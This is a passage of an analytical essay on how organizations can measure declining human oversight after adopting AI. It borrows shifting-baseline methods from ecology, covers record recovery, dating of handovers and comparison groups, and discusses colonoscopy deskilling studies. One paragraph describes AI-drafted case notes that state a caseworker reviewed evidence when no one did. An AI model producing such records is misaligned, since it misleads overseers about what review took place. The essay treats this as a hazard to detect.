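A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but its date can determine whether a population appears to have grown or shrunk. In *Choice of baseline affects historical population trends in hunted mammals*, Collins, Böhm and Collen (2020) estimated the past numbers of eight North American mammals using fur-harvest records from the Hudson's Bay Company and the Canadian government, and a population model first developed for marine species. The median change was a 4% increase between 1970 and 2009, but a 15% decrease between 1850 and 2009. Arctic foxes, bobcats, polar bears and beavers had all increased since 1970 but decreased since 1850.

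Both calculations can be right, because they measure change from different years. The 1850 figures come from a model of harvests rather than a count of animals, so they are less certain than a modern survey would be. But 1970 is a popular starting point largely because data are scarce before then. Bird trends in the United States and Canada have the same limitation, because they rely on a survey that began in the 1960s, well after major changes to the landscape (*Building a better baseline to estimate 160 years of avian population change*).

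An office that starts its records when it adopts AI could easily mistake a loss of control for a gain. Suppose its caseworkers caught 80% of wrong decisions in 2022. The office introduced an AI system in 2024, which caused so much confusion that they caught only 60%. By 2026 they had become used to the system and caught 66%. If its records began in 2024, the office would report a gain of 6 points, even though the rate was 14 points lower than in 2022.

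An earlier date isn't always better, though. Animal populations rise and fall naturally, and someone who starts counting at a peak may blame people for the next downturn. Similarly, an office shouldn't take its baseline from an unusually quiet month when caseworkers had plenty of time for each file.

### The objection that earlier practice was no ideal

The main objection to a pre-AI baseline is that the old way of working may not have been good enough to serve as a standard. Human reviewers were often tired, inconsistent or rushed, and handing some of their work to AI can give claimants better decisions. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, but they note that organizations often lack reliable data on how well the old process worked. Some long-standing processes are considered safe only by convention. Conservationists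 have had similar trouble with baselines. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012), in *Past Imperfect*, trace the idea of a baseline to the early days of North American ecology and argue that it was problematic then and still is.

The usual reply is that a reference point is used to measure change and doesn't by itself set the target. In the water directive, the reference condition is a river that people have left almost undisturbed, but a river can reach "good" status with slight changes from that condition. An office could likewise use 2022 as its reference point and decide, for good reasons, that it wants fewer human reviews than it had then.

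Suppose caseworkers used to get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and their colleagues caught 55 of those mistakes, so 45 reached claimants. Now an AI system gets 30 wrong and reviewers catch 9, so 21 reach claimants. Claimants are better off, and the office has good reason to keep the system. But reviewers now catch 30% of mistakes, down from 55%. If a faulty update raised the system's mistakes to 100 and reviewers still caught 30%, 70 would reach claimants, compared with 45 under the old arrangement. Comparing the current catch rate with the fixed baseline reveals that weakness without implying that the office should go back to the old arrangement.

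I think this reply succeeds against the claim that a flawed past makes a useless baseline. One remaining problem is that people easily slip from measuring against a reference point to aiming for it. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, describe a case from the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, where a British conservation agency set restoration goals in 2012 using data from the previous ten years. The agency ignored two centuries of losses and didn't consider bringing back the area's fish communities.

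A historical baseline can also make poor performance look acceptable if past performance was poor too. If reviewers caught 40% of mistakes before AI and catch 38% now, the ratio of current to past performance is 0.95, even though they miss most mistakes. A historical baseline therefore needs to be used alongside a standard for how many mistakes reviewers should catch.

### Fixing, documenting and revising a baseline

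The methods that ecologists and weather services use suggest some rules for an office. They are untested for human oversight, but they cost little.

The office should choose the measure, the types of claim and the baseline period before anyone knows which choice would look best. A full year is safer than a month because it covers seasonal peaks and staff holidays. If the office has no usable record from before it used AI, it should measure its present state and fix that as the baseline. This baseline will miss losses that have already happened, but the office can measure later ones against it.

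The record should state how staff counted, which claims they left out and why, how many cases they checked, and how uncertain the result is. It should also include a sample of the original case files, with personal details removed. Without the files, a later team that gets a different figure can't tell whether the reviewers changed or the scoring did.

The office can keep a rolling baseline for daily management as long as it keeps the fixed one too. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, does this with temperatures. *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) explains that WMO recommends updating the 30-year averages every decade, because farmers and power companies need to know what weather to expect now. For tracking climate change, WMO still recommends the fixed period from 1961 to 1990.

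Changing the baseline can change the result. TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data* reports that January 2021 was 0.43°C above the 1981–2010 average but only 0.24°C above the 1991–2020 average. Anyone who compared figures from before and after the switch without knowing the baseline had changed would have underestimated warming by 0.19°C.

An office will sometimes have to revise its baseline. If a new law abolishes a benefit that made up a third of the original claims, the office should recalculate the old figure without those claims. It should then publish results under both versions for at least a year, keep the original, and have someone outside the team that runs the AI system approve the change. The water directive requires countries to review the maximum ecological potential of modified rivers every six years. That is probably too slow for AI, so a yearly review seems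 more sensible. If managers want a revision because nobody could work the old way any more, the office should keep the baseline and discuss the target instead.

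## Recovering past practice from records and memories

An office that adopted AI without measuring anything first may still be able to recover part of its earlier practice. Conservation biologists often have to do the same, but Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet's Future* (2020) cites a 2010 analysis in which only 15% of assessments of long-term population decline used data more than 100 years old. Even a century is too short for the hawksbill turtle, whose numbers had crashed in places by about 1800.

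The missing evidence has to come from records that people made for other purposes, or from their memories. Both can mislead, but often in different ways, so each helps to check the other.

### How ecologists fill in a missing baseline

Rodrigues, Monsarrat and colleagues (2019), in *Unshifting the baseline*, propose a standard way to combine scattered ecological, historical and archaeological data by classifying each population by how far it departs from a baseline without human actions. Ruiz Leotaud (2019), in *Figuring out the total human impacts on biodiversity*, explains that this baseline is the population size researchers would expect today if people had never affected the species. They can estimate it from historical data, from an area where the species is still fairly intact, or from a better-known species. They then place each population in one of 11 categories, such as severe decrease,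 little change or local extinction.

The period the evidence comes from can differ by species. For the Gulf grouper, a large fish of the Gulf of California, the researchers went back to the 1940s, before industrial fishing. Historical records and old fishers described it as common then, while younger people now consider it rare. For bowhead whales in the Barents Sea, the researchers went back 400 years, before industrial whaling.

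A benefits office may also need different periods for different decisions. If it automated simple renewals in 2021 and disability claims in 2025, the last year of fully human practice differs between them. Broad categories also suit rough evidence, because old files may show clearly that caseworkers check far less than they used to, even if nobody can tell whether they once checked 80% of decisions or 90%.

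If the number of claims has doubled since 2021, caseworkers would probably check each one less thoroughly even without AI. The office therefore needs evidence beyond the 2021 figure to estimate what caseworkers would be doing today without it.

### Measuring fish in old photographs

Conventional fisheries data can't show how the reef fish of the Florida Keys changed before 1979, but a professional photographer in Key West took pictures of the fish that day-trippers caught between 1956 and 1985. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan combined these pictures with similar ones she took at the same docks in 2007, and identified and measured 1,275 fish.

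She worked in several steps:

- She established what the photographs showed. After each trip, the crew hung the largest fish on a display board, and the passenger who had caught the biggest one usually won a small pool of money. The pictures therefore showed trophies in every period.
- She dated them. The earliest pictures had dates on the back. Later ones didn't, but they included the name of the boat, and the company had used one boat from 1965 to 1979 and another from 1980 to 1985.
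- She used the display boards as a scale. Their height hadn't changed, so she could work out the length of each fish by comparing it with the board. She then estimated its weight from the usual relationship between length and weight in that species.
- She compared the results with official data. Fish that government samplers measured on one of the boats averaged 33 cm, against 42 cm for those in the 2007 photographs, which confirmed that the photographs showed unusually large fish.

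The average trophy fish shrank from 92 cm to 42 cm, and from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg, mostly because the species caught had changed. Large groupers made up 66% of the weight in the late 1950s, but by 2007 most of the trophies were small snappers. Within most groups of species, the fish hadn't become significantly shorter, but the average length of sharks fell by more than half.

An office could easily confuse these two kinds of change. The average time caseworkers spend on a file might fall because they rush every type of claim, or because the AI system has taken over the long cases. The office can tell which has happened only if it compares the time spent on the same type of claim in both periods.

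Bans in the 1990s stopped Florida's anglers from keeping two of the largest groupers, so the absence of these fish from the 2007 boards didn't show that they had disappeared from the reef. McClenachan repeated the analysis without the restricted species and still found a significant decline. Commercial fishing had already reduced the sharks in the 1930s and 1940s, so the 1950s baseline was not pristine.

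The customers don't seem to have minded. The inflation-adjusted price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 throughout the period, and the number of passengers per trip didn't fall between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among anglers. Similarly, an office that relied on satisfaction scores could miss a large change if the scores stayed steady.

### Correcting for what people recorded and kept

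For *Distorted Views of Biodiversity* (2010), Boakes, McGowan and colleagues compiled about 170,000 bird records from two centuries. They showed that changes in how people gathered data can distort the apparent trend. For example, if naturalists visit a forest twice as often, they will probably report more birds even if the number of birds stays the same.

Researchers can sometimes predict these gaps. Ecography's *Accessibility maps as a tool to predict sampling bias* describes written records of large mammals in South Africa between 1497 and 1920. A simple map of each place's distance from fresh water and European settlements predicted where the records came from. If nobody reported antelope in a remote dry area, this may only mean that few travellers went there.

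Offices also record some things more reliably than others, and these differences change over time. One way to correct for this is to borrow a method ecologists use to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many in a second catch have marks. The same arithmetic can estimate how many events a log missed.

Suppose a benefits office's error log for 2021 lists 40 decisions that caseworkers corrected. The archive of outgoing mail contains 60 letters correcting a decision, and 15 of the corrections appear in both records.

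estimated corrections = 40 × 60 ÷ 15 = 160

The log includes only 15 of the 60 corrections in the mail archive, so it probably captured about 25% of all corrections. Suppose that new software captures 90% of corrections and lists 90 for 2025, which implies a true total of about 100. The logged count more than doubled, but the estimated total fell from about 160 to about 100.

The method assumes that being in one record does not make a correction more likely to be in the other. If serious mistakes tend to end up in both, the estimate of 160 is too low. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 15 matches, and the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 200. The office would still have to find out whether caseworkers were missing more mistakes or the decisions contained fewer.

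People also don't keep records at random. *Bones, shells and baselines* (2025) asks whether people wrote down an old observation only because it was exceptional, or exaggerated it to attract settlers or investors. In 1620, John Mason, the governor of a colony in Newfoundland, wrote that cod were so thick near the shore that he could hardly row through them. The paper argues that such accounts are still valuable because they are often the closest thing we have to eyewitness evidence. In *Descent with modification*, Pooley (2018) advises ecologists to consider, as historians do, the circumstances in which someone produced a record.

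Anecdotes also need interpretation. Al-Abdulrazzak, Naidoo and colleagues (2012), in *Gaining Perspective on What We've Lost*, asked 50 people recruited online to read historical anecdotes and code how abundant the animals seemed. Their answers were generally consistent. An office could hide the dates on old emails and complaints and ask several people to score them for signs of careful checking. Agreement would show that the scorers understood the texts in the same way, although the writers could still have been wrong.

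Suppose an office destroys most claim files after three years but keeps those that went to appeal. Caseworkers may have taken extra care over contested claims, so the surviving files may make past practice look better than it was. The office should therefore compare those files with this year's appealed claims, as McClenachan compared trophy fish with other trophy fish.

### Dating each handover

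Most offices already have records that can show when a task passed from people to AI.

| Record | What it helps to date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation-of-authority schedule, which lists who may approve what | When management allowed the AI system to make a decision | Practice may have changed earlier or later |
| Permission settings and their change history | When the system became able to act | Staff may not have used the new permission |
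| Approval logs | When people stopped approving decisions one by one | A click doesn't show that anyone read the file |
| Staffing tables and job descriptions | When the office lost the people who did the work | Budget cuts may explain the loss |
| Old procedures and training manuals | When the official method changed | Staff may have ignored the official method |

These dates often differ for a single handover. Suppose the office wants to know when it handed over refusals of a housing supplement. Its records contain the following:

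- Until March 2024, the written procedure tells caseworkers to work out each award themselves before opening the AI system's draft.
- On 14 June 2024, an administrator gives the system permission to send refusal letters.
- Between June and September 2024, the share of refusals that a caseworker approves falls from 98% to 35%.
- On 2 December 2024, management revises the schedule of authority to let the system refuse small claims.
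- In April 2025, the office cuts two of its five posts for assessing the supplement by hand.

By the autumn of 2024, caseworkers were approving only about a third of refusals, but someone who had only the schedule would date the handover to December and treat that autumn as a period of human control. A baseline for who approves refusals should end before 14 June. If the office wants to know how well caseworkers judged claims on their own, the baseline should end even earlier, before they began to see AI drafts.

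Where a log is missing, the office can date the change to between the last evidence of the old practice and the first clear evidence of the new one. This range is less precise than a single date, but it is enough to put handovers in order, much as boat names were enough to order McClenachan's undated photographs.

The office could then keep a register with one line for each handover, recording the decision, the earliest and latest possible dates, who approved it and the supporting evidence. Each approval may have looked minor when management gave it, but a list of thirty in four years would show how much the office had delegated.

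Some handovers leave almost no official record. A caseworker may start pasting claims into a chatbot without telling anyone, and her manager will see only that she has become faster. The office has to ask people to learn about such handovers.

### Deleted logs, missing drafts and records written by AI

An office can also lose its evidence by keeping logs for only six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Providers have the same minimum for any logs they control, but they must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in 2033 could therefore find a full description of how a system from 2028 allowed people to intervene, but no evidence of whether anyone did.

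An office may keep logs for longer if it has a good reason, but data protection law generally requires organizations to delete personal data they no longer need. As a compromise, the office could keep monthly totals for each type of decision and a random sample of log entries with personal details removed. With 200 sampled entries a month, it could estimate what share of files caseworkers opened, to within about 7 percentage points for a single month or 2 points for a full year.

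Sometimes the important record never exists. Draft One, from the US company Axon, uses a language model to turn audio from a police officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer then edits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the software didn't save the original draft. Nobody could compare the finished report with the AI's draft, so a lawyer who found a false statement in the report might not be able to tell whether the AI or the officer had introduced it.

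California changed its law a few months later. Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

A benefits office should keep drafts for the same reason. If it keeps only the final letters, it can't distinguish a caseworker who rewrites half the drafts from one who approves them all unread. Comparing drafts with final letters is an imperfect test, since a caseworker may leave a draft unchanged because it was right. But if caseworkers changed 30% of drafts in the first year and now change 3%, the office has a specific drop to investigate.

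AI-written records are harder to use as evidence because they look complete. Suppose the system that drafts decisions also writes the case notes, and each note ends with "caseworker reviewed the medical evidence". That sentence may come from a template or the model's prediction of what normally happens. An investigator who used the notes to measure human review would find a rate of 100%, even if caseworkers had not reviewed the evidence.

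Even accurate AI notes can create a false trend. A busy caseworker in 2021 might have written "checked, OK", while the AI system writes three paragraphs about the same check. Anyone comparing the two would probably conclude that checking had become more thorough, when only the record-keeping had changed. Boakes and colleagues warn about the same sort of error with bird records.

The office can check the notes in a random sample of cases against evidence that the AI system can't write or edit. The document server's log shows whether anyone opened the medical report, and telephone records show whether anyone called the claimant. These sources have flaws too. For example, if managers reward caseworkers for opening files, some will open them without reading them.

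### Do people's baselines really shift?

Ten years after Pauly's essay, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested his idea by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest did. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the youngest had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

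Researchers have since found similar differences in many other places. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people perceived their environment. Older people held higher baselines in 55 of the 64 measures that could be classified, or 86%. A split this uneven would be extremely rare if both directions were equally likely. Even if the 13 unclear measures are counted as evidence against the pattern, 71% of all the measures still support it.

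The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources, where 22 of 23 classifiable measures fitted it, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change. The size of the difference varied a lot. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while other studies found almost no difference.

The review has important weaknesses. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, so small, weak studies counted as much as large, careful ones. The studies' average quality score was 2 out of 5. Soga and Gaston also suspect that fisheries researchers may not have published studies that found no effect. Some studies measured baselines only indirectly, by asking people how much things had changed. A fisher of 60 has lived through more change than one of 20, so their answers could differ even if both knew the history perfectly.

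All 73 studies compared older and younger people at a single point instead of following the same people over time, so the difference between the groups might not come from a baseline that falls with each generation. Older and younger people may have grown up in different circumstances that affect how they see nature, and each group's baseline could have stayed the same for decades.

The evidence from studies of birds in Britain is more mixed. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) compared 330 people's answers about ten species with long-term survey data. Older people's perceptions matched the data better, and older people were also more likely to think that three declining species needed more conservation.

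But researchers who later interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers in England who helped manage and monitor bird species or set targets for them didn't find the effect. Experience had no significant effect on how many birds of six species these people thought there were now, how many there could be at most, or how many there should be. With only 44 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but the researchers calculated that an effect of the size they saw would have made little practical difference even if a larger sample had confirmed it.

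The results don't necessarily conflict. People who monitor birds may see long-run counts as part of their work, and so depend less on what they remember. The interviews don't establish this, but if it is the explanation, an office could protect newcomers from a shifted baseline by routinely showing them the old figures. About four-fifths of the measures in Soga and Gaston's review came from fishers, farmers and others in similar work, who often have no such records. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on staff who oversee AI.

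### How accurately people remember

People may misremember past practice even if they took part in it. Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues tested this in *Setting the Record Straight* by interviewing about 250 fishers in Queensland, Australia, and then asking for their logbooks. For 74 fishers, they could compare remembered catches with written records, some decades old.

The fishers remembered extremes fairly well. A catch they described as good was larger than 89% of those in their logbooks for that period, while a poor one was larger than only 18%. These memories didn't become significantly less accurate with time.

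The fishers were worse at remembering a typical catch. For the past year, their estimates averaged 11% above the mean in their logbooks, although a gap that small could be due to chance. The gap grew by about 0.65 percentage points for each year further back, so a fisher recalling a catch from 20 years ago would overestimate it by roughly 24%. Large catches seem to have inflated the fishers' idea of a normal day. Fishers who keep logbooks may also have better memories than those who don't, so other fishers' estimates could be further off.

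If caseworkers remember in the same way, they will overstate how thorough they were on a typical day before AI. The office would get better answers by asking about a good day and a bad day separately. Thurstan and colleagues also helped fishers date their memories by first asking when they had bought a new boat or changed their equipment. An office could likewise ask caseworkers about a move to another building or a change of manager.

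Daw (2010), in *Shifting baselines and memory illusions*, suggests asking people when something last happened, so that they don't have to estimate an average. A caseworker might not know how many drafts she rejected in 2023, but may well remember when she last rejected one or worked out an award by hand. Daw also lists reasons why an accurate memory can give the wrong trend. A fisher whose skills and equipment keep improving may not notice that fish are getting scarcer. Similarly, caseworkers with better search software may find as many mistakes as before while reading much less of each file.

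Researchers' assumptions about memory can change their conclusions. In *How does the accuracy of fisher knowledge affect seahorse conservation status?* (2010), O'Donnell, Pajaro and Vincent combined interviews and logbooks from a small seahorse fishery in the Philippines. Their estimates of the seahorses' extinction risk differed greatly depending on how much they assumed fishers exaggerated past catches.

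An office should therefore estimate the change as a range. Suppose experienced caseworkers say they used to spend 20 minutes on a disability claim, and the log now shows 8. If they remember correctly, the time has fallen by 60%. If they overstate the old time by a quarter, it was really 16 minutes and the fall is 50%, which is still large. But if the log showed 15 minutes, the fall would be 25% or only about 6%, and whether much had changed would depend on how accurate their memories were.

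### Separating the ways people get the past wrong

Papworth and colleagues (2009) use a table comparing people's perceptions with independent data on what happened to distinguish several mistakes that researchers often lump together as shifting baseline syndrome.

Generational amnesia, which Pauly described, affects only people who arrived later. People with personal amnesia lived through the change but have forgotten it, and think the past was like the present. People with change blindness haven't noticed the change and still describe the old conditions as current. In a memory illusion, people remember a change that didn't happen or remember a real one wrongly.

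Researchers asked 50 people in Yorkshire, in northern England, about common birds and compared their answers with 20 years of survey data. Older people were more accurate about which species had been most common in the past, which suggests generational amnesia among the younger ones. But 36% of the participants believed that the birds of the past were the same as those of today. If these participants included people who were there but had forgotten the change or never noticed it, the belief can't be explained only by newcomers who never knew the past.

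The same comparison would work in a staff survey about AI if the office has recovered some reliable figures. Suppose its server logs show that caseworkers opened the file before approving 95% of decisions in 2022 and 62% in 2026. Team leaders double-checked 10% of decisions in both years. The survey asks caseworkers to estimate these figures. The following answers from five caseworkers are invented for illustration.

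| Caseworker | Joined | Question | Estimate for 2022 | Estimate for 2026 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2015 | Files opened | 95% | 60% | Accurate memory |
| Ben | 2025 | Files opened | 65% | 60% | Generational amnesia |
| Carla | 2014 | Files opened | 60% | 60% | Personal amnesia |
| David | 2016 | Files opened | 95% | 95% | Change blindness |
| Eva | 2013 | Decisions double-checked | 40% | 10% | Memory illusion |

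Without the logs, the office couldn't interpret these answers. Ana and Eva both report a steep fall, but only Ana is right. Carla and David both report no change, which would be correct in an office where nothing had changed. So an office that deletes its logs after six months also loses its means of checking what people remember.

A single answer is weak evidence, even when it can be checked against the logs. Ben wasn't there in 2022 and may be guessing. To show generational amnesia, the office would have to find that long-serving staff, as a group, came closer to the logged figure than newcomers did. David may be describing his own habits, which could be better than average. People can also misjudge work they have just done, as software developers have when estimating how much AI speeds them up.

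The explanations call for different responses. Ben needs to learn how the office used to work, and Carla might recover some of her memory by looking through her old cases. David needs to see the current figures. Eva's answer shouldn't count as evidence that oversight has declined, although it may be worth asking what gave her that impression. A single training session probably won't be enough for any of them, because Soga and Gaston point out that giving people information about past environments often has a limited and short-lived effect.

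The office should survey staff before showing them the logged figures, since people who have seen the figures may repeat them as memories. It should also try to reach former staff. Caseworkers who disliked the AI system may have been the first to leave, so those who remain could give too favourable an account of the change. If the office has time for only a few interviews, it should start with experienced caseworkers who are about to retire, and ask them to work through two or three old claims by hand while someone takes notes.

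## Keeping some work free of AI as a comparison

Old files and interviews may show that caseworkers check claims less thoroughly than they did in 2022, but they can't show whether AI is the reason. Claims may have become more complicated, or the best caseworkers may have retired. To separate the effect of AI from other causes, an office needs a comparison group of people, tasks or units that continue without AI under otherwise similar conditions.

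### How ecologists build comparisons

The simplest ecological comparison uses a reference site, such as a river that people have barely touched. *Water quality in reference watersheds in the United States* notes that sediment and nutrients wash off undisturbed land too. Researchers need to know how much before they attribute the rest to a farm. But the reference site may always have differed from the site it is compared with. *How experimental biology and ecology can support evidence-based decision-making in conservation* points out that control sites are often protected areas, which may not resemble the places that people use.

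Ecologists can avoid part of this problem by fencing off a plot next to an unfenced one. *Responses of African Savanna Trees to Large Herbivore Extinction and Rewilding* (Coverdale, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes three such pairs in Kenya. The researchers measured the trees in 1999, when they put up electric fences to keep out elephants, giraffes, impala and other large herbivores. By 2016, trees inside the fences averaged 2.37 metres tall, compared with 1.49 metres outside. The team removed the fences in 2017. Within about two years the height difference had disappeared, but the formerly fenced plots still had more trees.

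Averill, Mortensen and colleagues (2017), in *A regional assessment of white-tailed deer effects on plant invasion*, pooled 223 pairs of fenced and unfenced plots at 23 sites in the eastern United States. They warn that fences support vines and give birds a place to perch, that forests with no deer at all are unrealistic, and that earlier browsing may still affect the plants inside. An AI-free team could have similar problems, because managers may pay it unusual attention and its members may keep habits they picked up while using AI.

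### Before-after-control-impact studies

A before-after-control-impact (BACI) study measures an affected site and a control site, both before and after the change. Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, explain that this accounts for differences that already existed between the sites. The usual estimate is:

effect = change at the affected site − change at the control site

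Suppose two teams in a benefits office take two tests in which they review files without AI. The files contain errors planted to see whether reviewers catch them. Between the tests, one team uses AI in its daily work and the other doesn't.

| Team | Errors caught before | Errors caught after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 80% | 62% | −18 points |
| Doesn't use AI | 76% | 70% | −6 points |

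The estimated effect of AI is −18 − (−6) = −12 points. A manager who looked only at the AI team would blame AI for all 18 points, although 6 of them may be due to something that affected both teams, such as a new law. A manager who compared the teams only at the end would see a gap of 8 points and miss the AI team's initial 4-point lead.

The estimate assumes that the first team would also have lost 6 points if it had not used AI. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. It would be wrong if, for example, the office had moved its best reviewers out of the first team during the year. Managers can't test it directly, but they can check whether the two teams' results rose and fell together in the quarters before the first team started using AI.

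This method also needs a lot of data, because all four percentages are uncertain. If each percentage is based on 200 planted errors, the margin of error on the 12-point loss is about 12 points either way, and with 800 it is about 6 points.

Ecologists have some evidence that the extra work is worthwhile. *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems* (Haristoy, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 experiments that reduced the flow of rivers or artificial channels. BACI experiments found effects about 2.1 times as large as before-after experiments did, and about 1.7 times as large as experiments that compared sites only afterwards. The BACI experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as scale, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

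Even so, such studies are uncommon. Christie and colleagues found that only 23% of studies of conservation measures used either a BACI or a randomized design, compared with 36% of studies of social programmes. *Evidence for the effects of decommissioning man-made structures on marine ecosystems globally* found that only about 3% of articles on removing oil platforms and other structures from the sea used a BACI design, although environmental law requires before-and-after measurement. Such studies need measurements from before the change, and people often think of taking them too late.

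### Three comparisons for an office

An office can adapt these designs by setting aside randomly chosen tasks for staff to do without AI, letting some units adopt AI later than others, or running drills in which staff take the work back.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | When to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks without AI | Speed and quality with and without AI; skill, if the office also has results from before AI | Slower or worse work on those tasks | AI clearly prevents serious harm and nothing can replace it |
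| Units that adopt later | The effect on a whole team, including its skill and routines | Some units wait for the benefits | The old system is dangerous or failing |
| Manual drills | Whether staff can take the work back, and how fast | Staff time and a temporary backlog | A mistake or delay on a live case could injure someone |

Software could pick 5% of new claims at random and hide the AI draft from the caseworker. If the office handles 4,000 claims a month and each takes 20 minutes longer by hand, this adds about 67 hours of work a month, or a little under half a full-time post. The software should choose the claims because caseworkers would probably pick easy ones.

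Even a small comparison can be useful. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which developers at a firm tried similar tasks with and without an AI agent. On the first day they completed 9 of 12 tasks without the agent and 3 of 12 with it. On the second day they completed 5 of 9 without it and 1 of 9 with it. The samples are too small to show how useful the agent is, but the results could keep a manager from assuming that it saves time.

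Speed and completion rates don't show whether people still understand the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students with coding agents could finish programming tasks without understanding the code. An office that wants to measure skill should ask caseworkers to explain some of their decisions, or test them afterwards without AI.

Letting units adopt AI at different times is closest to a before-after-control-impact study. An office with six branches could draw lots for the order and measure all six before the first one starts. This captures changes that a comparison of random tasks may miss, such as experienced staff no longer training new ones. But the comparison ends when the last branch adopts AI, so the office would have to keep one team AI-free for longer to detect slow losses.

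In a drill, staff do the whole job without AI for a day or more. The World Economic Forum compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that institutions should require such practice instead of leaving it to individuals. A benefits office would record how many claims its staff completed, how many they got wrong, and what kept them from completing the rest. Staff may remember the rules but find that nobody has access to the old calculation software.

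The Kenyan experiment suggests why a drill is worth running even if staff have kept their skills. When the grazers returned, some changes reversed quickly and others didn't. Similarly, caseworkers might regain their speed after a week of practice, while the office would still lack the three posts it had cut. Frequent drills keep people in practice, which helps the office but means the drilled staff no longer represent their colleagues.

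The ethical problem with withholding AI is most obvious in medicine. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 59.1% of patients examined with AI and 46.6% of those examined without it. If that difference is typical, withholding AI from 1,000 patients would mean that doctors find adenomas in about 125 fewer of them.

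An office can often reduce the harm by having the caseworker decide first and then running the AI as a check. Drills can use copies of closed cases. But people who expect help may try less hard. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mammography study in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

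### What happened to unaided colonoscopies in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues' study is the best-known attempt to measure whether professionals get worse at unaided work after they start using AI. It took place at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. As part of a larger trial, the centres used the date of each colonoscopy to decide whether it would be done with AI. The system turned on or off automatically, so doctors who used AI on some days still worked without it on others.

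The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in about the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

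On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Someone who compared only the two kinds of day would conclude that AI had raised detection by about 3 points. But 25.3% is about 3 points below the rate before AI arrived, although that drop could be due to chance. A doctor who joined one of these centres in 2022 might have taken 22.4% as the normal unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the fall in the unaided rate could partly explain why earlier randomized trials found such large benefits from AI, because the doctors in the unaided group may already have been using it on other patients.

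All four centres adopted AI within three weeks of one another, so the study has no control site. It only compares results before and after, and can't rule out other causes. The most worrying is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

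Chance may also have played a part. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as would happen if their first three months had been unusually good. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the average number found per colonoscopy hardly changed. If a fifth centre without AI had also lost 5 points that winter, very little of the fall could be attributed to AI.

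A Norwegian trial that shares an author with the Polish study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal, while inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

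Pedersen and colleagues think the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still switching between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI. That is plausible, but an office that never intends to stop using AI could not count on the same recovery. The Norwegian trial also lacked a group that never used AI, and its inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

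Other evidence is mixed too. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish study gives other institutions a good reason to measure unaided skill, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they will lose.

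### Why METR's second trial went wrong

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem when it tried to keep a comparison group of software developers. Its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), went fairly well. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these tasks the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI.

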